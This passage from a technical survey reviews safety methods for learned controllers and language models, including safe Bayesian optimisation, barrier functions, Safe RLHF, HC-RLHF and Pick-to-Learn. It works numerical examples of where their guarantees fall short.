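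Cosner and colleagues call their learning "safety-aware" because it generally avoids unsafe settings but sometimes tries one. Safe Bayesian optimisation is meant to avoid them entirely. Bayesian optimisation searches for the best settings in few experiments by estimating each setting's performance and the uncertainty of that estimate. In 2015, Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt, a version that tests a setting only if its performance is very likely to be above a safe threshold.

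Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, used a modified SafeOpt to tune two numbers in the position controller of a small drone. They had to supply a safe first setting, though it flew poorly. The algorithm then tested only settings whose estimated performance was at least two standard deviations above the threshold. The model estimated that each of these had about a 98% chance of being safe, compared with 69% for the walking robot. In 30 experiments, the algorithm never tested an unsafe setting, and the drone ended with a fast, smooth response. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have started with a setting that makes the drone unstable. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends the method to several safety conditions at once.

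This caution is appropriate when a single bad trial hurts someone. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) describes using it to choose electrical stimulation for the spinal cord of a tetraplegic patient, where a bad choice is often painful. The search took 564 trials over ten weeks, which is far more than a car owner would tolerate.

The guarantee is also weaker in practice than in theory. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, point out that, to their knowledge, all earlier implementations replaced the proven width of the uncertainty band with a rule of thumb, usually the two standard deviations that Berkenkamp and colleagues used. The proof then no longer applies, and in numerical experiments the true performance sometimes fell outside the band. The proven width is hard to use because it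 depends on a norm, a number that roughly measures how large and uneven the unknown performance function is, and engineers have no reliable way to bound it in advance. The algorithm can try unsafe settings if they guess too low, and *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) warns that it can stop exploring if they guess too high.

Fiedler and colleagues propose relying on a limit on measurement noise and a limit on how fast performance changes between settings, which engineers can check more easily. Suppose a setting has a measured performance of 10, the noise is at most 1, and performance changes by at most 5 per unit. If performance of at least 4 is safe, every setting within 1 unit is safe, because 10 − 1 − 5 = 4. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) still uses the norm but deliberately overestimates it from the data, with a proof of safety.

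### Barriers as part of the training

A barrier can also influence learning without acting as a filter. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm infers a reward that would explain a set of demonstrations and trains a controller to earn it. Yang, Chen and Gombolay (2022) added a barrier to this process in *Safe Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Control Barrier Function*. They trained a neural network to give positive values to states from the demonstrations and negative values to 1,024 computer-generated states close to obstacles. They then trained the controller to imitate the demonstrations, penalising it whenever it broke the barrier condition.

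| Simulated task | Collision rate without barrier | Collision rate with barrier | Success rate without barrier | Success rate with barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race car, 8 obstacles | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Race car, 16 obstacles | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Drone, 32 obstacles | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Collisions became less frequent in all three tasks, though the drone results varied so much between runs that the halving is uncertain. The barrier condition is one term in a sum, so the controller can trade it against imitation, just as the reward in *Drive My Way* let a car trade safety for speed. Yang and colleagues attribute the many remaining collisions to this balance and suggest adding a shield, a component that blocks unsafe actions. Nobody has proved their learned barrier correct, so even a filter based on it would not guarantee safety. *Learning Neural Control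 Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) does use a barrier learned from demonstrations as a filter, which raises the question of how far people's behaviour can reveal a safety limit.

### Preferences only when the risk is low

A different kind of separation applies preferences only in situations that look safe. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RESPOND*, built a driving system in which a language model helps choose actions such as accelerating or changing lane. The system rates the risk from vehicles ahead and behind from 0 to 1. If both values are below 0.75, the user's preferences can guide the choice. If either is 0.75 or above, the system ignores the preferences and reuses a response that has worked before. If there is none, the language model chooses, restricted by fixed rules where a stored strategy applies.

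The system learned a "Sporty" style from about 20 corrections in a single session, such as an instruction to accelerate when it proposed keeping its speed. On a simulated four-lane highway, its average speed rose from 16.90 to 19.39 m/s, and the share of trips without a collision fell from 100% to 80%.

One trip in five ended in a collision, although Chen, Huang and colleagues write that the threshold ensures that personalisation never overrides safety-critical responses. Their claim may be true at every moment, but the threshold is applied to present risk, which is a likely reason for the collisions. Accelerating into a gap can be low-risk now and leave the car with no good option two seconds later. The system also decides only once a second, in which time the car covers about 19 m. A barrier condition that accounts for braking distance would limit the approach before the situation became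 dangerous. There is no proof that a car below the threshold of 0.75 can always stay safe.

### Whether a constraint makes soundness redundant

If a hard constraint or filter works perfectly, the controller obeys the rules whatever score it optimizes. The score still determines which safe option the car takes, and that choice matters when the model or the measurements are slightly wrong.

Suppose a car can choose a distance margin of x metres from a pedestrian, which leaves a progress margin of 4 − x. A hard constraint keeps both margins at zero or above.

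| Score | Weights (distance, progress) | Score as a function of x | Chosen x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | (1, 2) | x + 2 × (4 − x) = 8 − x | 0 |
| Weighted minimum | (1, 2) | min(x, 8 − 2x) | 2.67 |
| Weighted minimum | (20, 1) | min(20x, 4 − x) | 0.19 |

The weighted sum puts the car exactly at the limit of the distance rule, so if a camera places the pedestrian half a metre too far away, the car breaks the rule. Unless the two weights are equal, the sum always reduces one of the margins to zero. The weighted minimum with the same weights leaves 2.67 m to spare, because it increases the smaller weighted margin until the two are equal.

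With weights of (20, 1), however, the weighted minimum leaves a margin of only 0.19 m, and the same camera error again leads to a violation. The score is still sound, but soundness does not guarantee a margin large enough to absorb such errors.

A designer who wants at least half a metre in this example could cap the distance weight at seven times the progress weight. Tightening the constraint to x ≥ 0.5 is simpler, works with any score, and doesn't limit what the software can learn from the user. The objection is right that an exact, enforceable constraint provides the formal safety and that soundness adds nothing to it.

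Soundness still makes the score safe for ranking recorded trajectories, where no planner enforces a constraint. It also means that the score is consistent with the constraint about which trajectories are acceptable. An unsound score may repeatedly lead to actions that the filter has to correct, and Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such conflicts made the system switch rapidly back and forth. However, a sound score can express fewer preferences, so a more flexible score may be the better choice if the designer's constraint is reliable.

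### When no safe input exists

In the earlier case of a car travelling at 6 m/s with a pedestrian 5 m ahead, the barrier function that includes the braking distance is 5 − 2 − 3.6 = −0.6. With α = 1, the condition requires braking at 5.5 m/s² or harder, but the car can brake at no more than 5 m/s², so the filter's optimisation problem has no solution. The approaches differ in how they handle this.

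| Approach | Behaviour when no safe input exists |
|---|---|
| Hard constraint on the whole plan, as in 4C | The solver reports that there is no solution |
| Barrier filter of Ames and colleagues | The program gives up performance goals first, but it has no solution if the barrier condition and the input limits still conflict |
| Tuned filter of Cosner and colleagues | The researchers count the case as unsafe and keep the robot's speed between −0.2 and 0.3 m/s |
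| Perfect filter of Oh and colleagues | The case cannot arise from a safe start; their approximate filters switch to a learned best-effort manoeuvre |
| Safe Bayesian optimisation | The search cannot begin without a safe setting; later it can stay with settings it considers safe |
| Barrier as a training penalty | The controller doesn't check, and does whatever its training favours |
| RESPOND | The system reuses a stored response or asks the language model for a cautious action |
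| Maximising a sound score | The planner picks the least negative score, so the user's weights can decide which rule it breaks |

A controller with a constraint or filter also needs a fallback manoeuvre, such as braking as hard as possible, because a car keeps moving even when the solver finds no solution.

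## Safety limits learned from people, and guarantees that hold with high probability

The constraints and filters in the previous section need a rule that a computer can check, such as a minimum distance in metres. Some limits are hard to write that way. A delivery robot shouldn't alarm the people it passes, and a chatbot shouldn't give harmful advice, but nobody has a formula for "alarming" or "harmful". People can often recognise examples of either, so researchers have also tried to learn these limits from people's answers.

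### A reward to maximise and a cost to limit

The usual approach is to learn two scores. The learned reward measures how much people like a behaviour, and the learned cost measures how unsafe they find it. The software then looks for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that solves this problem:

maximise the average reward

subject to: average cost ≤ limit

For language models, separate reward and cost models go back to Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training a language model to give answers that people prefer. Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on comparisons of how helpful two answers were, and a cost model on comparisons of how harmful they were. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) explains, the training then maximises the average of

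reward − λ × (cost − limit)

The number λ works like the penalties discussed earlier, except that the software adjusts it during training, raising it while the average cost is above the limit and lowering it once the cost is below.

Suppose a car can drive briskly, with a reward of 10 and a cost of 3, or carefully, with a reward of 7 and a cost of 0.5, and the cost limit is 1. With λ = 1, brisk driving scores 10 − 2 = 8 and careful driving scores 7 + 0.5 = 7.5, so the car drives briskly and exceeds the limit. λ then rises, and once it passes 1.2, careful driving scores higher.

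The car can do better than always driving carefully, though. If it drives briskly on one trip in five, its average cost is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, exactly the limit, and its average reward is 7.6 instead of 7. The constraint limits only the average, so the car can incur three times the permitted cost on a fifth of its trips.

### How a learned limit goes wrong

A cost learned from comparisons can fail in the same ways as a learned reward. Suppose someone compares A and B from the running example and says that B is more dangerous because it is faster. The cost "top speed − 6" fits that answer because it gives −1 to A and 1 to B. But it gives −2 to C, the trajectory that passes 1 m from the pedestrian. With a limit of 0, the planner is allowed to choose C but not B.

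Comparisons also can't determine where the limit lies, because they depend only on differences between costs. The cost "top speed − 8" fits the same answer but makes B count as safe too. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, therefore also use a "safe" or "unsafe" label for each trajectory. They treat the label as a comparison with an imaginary trajectory exactly at the limit, whose cost is zero. A trajectory with a cost of −2 then has a 0.88 probability of being safe.

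A cost model can rank and label every trajectory correctly and still misjudge a policy. Suppose nine of a robot's trajectories cost 10 each, the tenth costs 150, and the limit on the average is 20. The true average is 24, which is over the limit. A model that gives the tenth trajectory a cost of 60 still ranks it last and labels it unsafe, but estimates the average at 15, which is under the limit.

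Li and colleagues argue that Bradley-Terry cost models tend to make this mistake. These models produce roughly symmetric cost distributions, whereas real costs often have a long tail. A robot that has just hit an obstacle is more likely to get into further trouble, so a bad run can have a cost many times that of an ordinary one.

The PbCRL method adds a "dead zone" to the training, which pushes the cost of an unsafe trajectory above a margin instead of just above zero. With a margin of 1, an unsafe trajectory with a cost of 1 adds 0.69 to the loss instead of 0.31, so training raises its cost more strongly. While the policy is learning, people label small batches of its new trajectories, and PbCRL adjusts the margin to bring the predicted share of unsafe trajectories closer to the labelled share.

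They tested the method on simulated robots, including three navigation tasks with obstacles. The table shows the true average cost of the finished policies.

| Task | Limit | Trained with the true costs | PbCRL | Bradley-Terry cost model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 20.70 | 18.50 | 26.97 |
| Push | 35 | 36.17 | 34.86 | 41.85 |
| Button | 40 | 38.25 | 37.51 | 50.78 |

The Bradley-Terry model exceeded the limit in all three tasks, as expected from the argument. But in a walking task, its average cost was 4.91, below the limit of 5, and it earned more reward than PbCRL. Policies trained with the true costs also exceeded the limit in two of the three navigation tasks, so some violations come from the training method rather than the cost model.

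Li and colleagues prove that the dead zone raises the learned cost of unsafe trajectories, but they don't prove that the cost reaches the right level. In their experiments, a margin of 0.1 was too small and a margin of 2 made the policy too cautious. Their method also assumes that people label trajectories without mistakes.

### Safety hidden in a crowd's answers

Preference data often reflect both safety and other aims. One person may choose a faster drive and another a smoother one, but both choose drives without crashes. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) studied whether software can learn this shared concern for safety from people's choices. They model each user's reward as a personal part plus a large penalty for every unsafe step, and the penalty is the same for everyone.

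If this penalty, like the fixed penalties discussed earlier, is large enough to outweigh any difference in personal taste, all users rank every safe trajectory above every unsafe one. Lin and Brown prove that a single reward model fitted to unlimited answers of this kind produces the same ranking of safe over unsafe trajectories. The assumption that safety outweighs taste for every user is strong, and a user who likes rolling stops violates it.

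A single model also learns the majority's goals. Once one group supplies a large enough share of the answers, the model's whole ranking matches that group's. With ten trajectories, the share that guarantees this is between 50% and 90%, depending on how far apart the group ranks the trajectories that users disagree about. A designer who adds this model to the reward for a new task therefore rewards the machine for pursuing the majority's old goals as well.

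Lin and Brown instead learn a range of behaviours, or skills. Their software infers each user's type from that user's answers and learns behaviour to match. For a new task, another policy chooses which skill to use at each step and earns reward only for the task. If every skill avoids what all the users avoid, switching between skills should also be safe.

The table gives averages over six simulated tasks, with reward relative to a method that knows the true safety penalty and cost relative to one that ignores safety.

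| Method | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task reward plus one model of the crowd, equally weighted | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Skills learned from the crowd (two versions) | 0.92–0.93 | 0.02–0.03 |
| Task reward plus a model trained on safety comparisons only | 1.04 | 0.01 |

On average, the skills did better than adding a model of the crowd, though one version of the skills had a higher cost in one task (0.166 versus 0.101). Separate safety comparisons worked best, which supports Dai and colleagues' approach where a designer can ask about safety directly.

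All the answers came from simulated users. When the researchers reversed some answers at random, safety got worse but task performance hardly changed, so a designer who monitored only performance would miss the problem.

### Asking for the reason

Another option is to ask people why they prefer something. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a person first says whether each of two short clips is safe. The person says which is better only if both are safe.

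The model is trained to give the preferred clip a probability of 1 if safety decided the answer and 0.75 if something else did. A target of 0.75 corresponds to a gap of about 1.1 points between the two clips' scores. No finite gap reaches a target of 1, so training keeps pushing those scores apart, and differences in safety tend to outweigh other differences. If both clips are unsafe, the software records a tie, even if one car touches the grass briefly and the other drives across it.

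The researchers tested this in a car-racing game where leaving the road counts as unsafe. From 600 recorded drives, the software learned a world model, a simulator that predicts what happens after each action. A person drove in this simulator for about five minutes, sometimes leaving the road on purpose, and then answered 500 questions about clips from those drives. All the learning took place inside the simulator, so it caused no new accidents in the actual game, although the original recordings had to include some unsafe driving.

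In ten test drives, the car trained with reasons spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on plain preferences. It slowed down for bends, and it earned significantly less reward than the better-scoring of the two other versions. Each question took about eight seconds to answer, including less than a second for giving a reason.

The method tolerated wrong answers about safe clips much better than wrong answers about unsafe ones. The car still rarely left the road when the researchers corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips. When they corrupted answers about unsafe clips, the method still worked to some extent with up to 10% errors but failed above 15%. The main results also rely on one person's answers.

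Kazantzidis and colleagues offer a proof that reward models trained this way prioritize safety. The proof shows that answers about safety affect the model more strongly while its predictions are uncertain. It doesn't bound how often the trained car leaves the road, because safety is still only one influence on a single score.

### What a high-probability guarantee promises

When nobody can prove a policy is always safe, engineers can test it and work out how far to trust the result. A high-probability guarantee is a statement that a safety condition holds except with a stated small probability, given assumptions about the data. Safe Bayesian optimisation gives such a guarantee about the settings it tries.

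Such statements often contain two probabilities, as in "with 99% confidence, at most 3% of drives break the rule". The 3% is the largest share of drives that may break the rule. The 99% describes the procedure behind the claim. If engineers repeated that procedure many times with fresh data, at most 1% of the repetitions would produce a false claim. Raising the confidence to 99.9% makes the claim more reliable but doesn't lower the 3% limit, so the car is no safer.

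### A safety test on unused data

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added such a guarantee to Safe RLHF. Their method, HC-RLHF, works as follows:

1. Set aside some of the prompts, which are the questions and instructions that users give a language model.
2. Train a candidate model on the other prompts, with a stricter cost limit than the real one so that the candidate is likely to pass the test.
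3. Have the candidate answer the reserved prompts, and score each answer with the learned cost model.
4. From these scores, calculate an upper bound on the candidate's average cost that is correct with probability 1 − δ.
5. Release the candidate only if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

The test must use prompts that were not used in training, because training selects a candidate partly for looking safe on the training prompts. The candidate's cost on those prompts is probably an underestimate, for the same reason that a planner tends to overrate the trajectory it picks. In the proof, "No Solution Found" counts as a safe outcome, which is correct only if the designer's fallback is safe.

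The calculation is easy to follow for a car. If every drive has a cost between 0 and 1, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives the bound

upper bound = average cost in the test + √( ln(1/δ) / (2 × number of drives) )

Suppose the limit is 0.10, δ is 0.05, and the car averages 0.06 over 1,000 unused drives. The square root is √(2.996 / 2,000) = 0.039, so the bound is 0.099 and the policy passes. With only 500 drives, the same average gives a bound of 0.115. The policy then fails because there is less evidence, though the car may be just as safe.

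Chittepu and colleagues mainly use a bound based on Student's t-test, which accounts for the spread of the costs. If the 1,000 costs had a standard deviation of 0.15, this bound would be 0.068. It is tighter because it assumes that averages over repeated tests are normally distributed. This assumption is usually a good approximation for large samples, but not when costs have the long tails that Li and colleagues describe.

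Suppose one drive in 10,000 ends in a crash with a cost of 1,000 and all the others cost nothing. The true average cost is 0.1. A sample of 1,000 drives has a 90% chance of containing no crash, and the t-test bound is then zero because every observed cost is zero. With a limit of 0.05, the t-test would pass this unsafe policy about 90% of the time, instead of the intended 5% or less. Hoeffding's inequality avoids this error, but its margin grows with the largest possible cost. Here the margin would be 39, so the policy would fail.

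The guarantee also covers only one test. With δ = 0.05, a designer who retrains after each failure and reuses the same reserved data could have up to a 50% chance of passing an unsafe policy within ten attempts.

Chittepu and colleagues trained three small language models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They ran the whole procedure 30 times on the smallest one with δ = 0.1, and it never returned a model that exceeded the cost limit. This agrees with the theory, but all 30 candidates passed the test, so the experiment didn't show that the test can catch an unsafe one. In another experiment, they tightened the limit in steps. Ordinary Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest limits and HC-RLHF met all five, in a single trial of each.

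A model can meet a limit on average cost and still give some very harmful answers. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) reports that RAD, a newer method by Chittepu and colleagues, constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average.

### Pick-to-Learn: designing and certifying with the same data

Reserving data for a test leaves less for the design, which is expensive when each example is a real flight or drive. Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, describe a way to use all the data for both. Each example records something uncertain that the controller has to cope with, such as the gusts of wind during one flight. The designer supplies any algorithm that builds a controller from examples, and a yes-or-no check, such as whether the drone reached its goal without a collision. The procedure is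 a loop:

1. Start with a simple controller and an empty training list.
2. Check the controller on every example that isn't on the list. If it passes them all, stop.
3. Otherwise, add the example with the worst failure to the list, build a new controller from the list, and go back to step 2.

The guarantee depends on how many examples end up on the list. Suppose there are 500 examples and the loop stops after using 20. The final controller passes the other 480, which work somewhat like a test set because they weren't used to build it. But they are weaker evidence than a real test set, because the procedure checked all 500 when it chose the 20. If the controller passed 480 real test examples, we could conclude with 99% confidence that it fails in at most 1% of future cases. The formula that Paccagnan and colleagues use gives a bound of 7.7% at the same confidence. Raising the confidence to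 99.9999% increases the bound only to about 10.8%.

The test of Pick-to-Learn used a simulated drone that had to reach a target in gusty wind without entering forbidden areas. With 50 recorded wind patterns, Pick-to-Learn guaranteed an average success rate of over 64%, compared with 38% for an established method that first builds a cautious model of the drone's behaviour. Both guarantees hold with 99.2% confidence.

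A guarantee of 64% would be far too low for a car near pedestrians, and much of the shortfall comes from the small number of examples. The procedure built the first controller from one wind pattern. Even if that controller had passed the other 49, the formula would have guaranteed a success rate of only about 87%.

Pick-to-Learn calculates its guarantee after the design is finished and doesn't restrict how the design algorithm works. But it has to control which examples the algorithm uses, so it can't certify a controller that was built without it.

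### Some of the time or every time

A sound score gives a different kind of assurance, because its proof covers every trajectory and every choice of weights.

| | Sound score | HC-RLHF | Pick-to-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it guarantees | A positive score means that the trajectory obeys the formula | The average learned cost is within the limit | The controller fails the check in at most a stated share of future cases |
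| Chance that the guarantee is false | None | At most δ | At most δ |
| Main assumptions | The formula is right, and the trajectory is what the machine really does | Test prompts resemble those in use, and the cost model measures harm | The examples are independent and resemble future cases |

An average failure rate also doesn't show where the failures occur. If 2% of a car's drives are at night, and the car breaks the rule on all of those drives and no others, it still meets a 3% limit on the share of bad drives. The guarantee does not protect a passenger who travels only at night.

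The statistical guarantees also stop applying when conditions change. Chittepu and colleagues note that people may rephrase harmful requests to get past a language model's safeguards, so prompts that were rare in the test become common. Similarly, a guarantee based on testing a car in summer does not cover icy roads. Pick-to-Learn also requires that the uncertain events not depend on the controller. Wind meets this condition, but pedestrians may not, because they react to how a car drives.

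Each user's preferences lead to a different controller, so a certificate for one user's controller does not apply to another's, whereas a soundness proof covers all users at once. If a manufacturer certified 1,000 personal controllers separately with δ = 0.01, up to ten of the certificates could be false on average.

The two kinds of guarantee could also be combined. The proof behind 4C covers the planned trajectory but not the car's actual motion. Pick-to-Learn accepts any property that software can check, including a temporal logic formula, so a designer could use it to bound how often the real car violates the formula that its plan satisfies. This would require enough recorded disturbances and a new run for each user.

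### When the cost labels are mistaken

HC-RLHF certifies the learned cost, which may differ from the true harm. In the car example, the policy passed with an average learned cost of 0.06 and a bound of 0.099. Suppose the people who labelled the training videos overlooked a kind of close pass that occurs on 3% of the policy's drives, so the model gives those drives a cost of 0 instead of 1. The true average is then 0.09. With correct costs, the bound from the same test would have been 0.129, above the limit of 0.10.

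More testing doesn't correct this error. With a million drives, the bound on the learned cost would fall to 0.061, but the true average would still be 0.09, so the certificate would look more precise while understating the harm by about a third. Training can also make the error larger, because the policy can earn reward through close passes that the model doesn't detect, without being penalised for them.

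HC-RLHF requires an average cost of at most zero, but its training data don't determine how much harm that limit allows, even if every label is right. Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model only on comparisons, leaving out the terms that Dai and colleagues used to separate harmful answers from harmless ones. Adding 5 to every cost would fit the comparisons equally well, but it could make a language model that meets the limit fail it.

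Some independent evidence suggests that HC-RLHF reduces harm. When a GPT-4-class model compared answers to 100 prompts, it judged those from a version of Llama trained with HC-RLHF less harmful than those from Safe RLHF 46% of the time and more harmful 29% of the time. This suggests that HC-RLHF produces less harmful answers than Safe RLHF, but it doesn't show that either method keeps harm below a given level.

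A designer can reduce the dependence on the cost model by having careful reviewers judge the candidate's behaviour on the reserved cases directly. The bound then applies to the reviewers' average verdict, and errors in the learned cost can no longer make an unsafe candidate pass. Reviewers are slower than a cost model, so they can judge fewer cases and the margin is wider. They can also share the blind spots of the people who labelled the training data. If the close passes are hard to see on video, the reviewers need other information, such as measured distances, which the designer could also use to write that part of the limit as an explicit rule.
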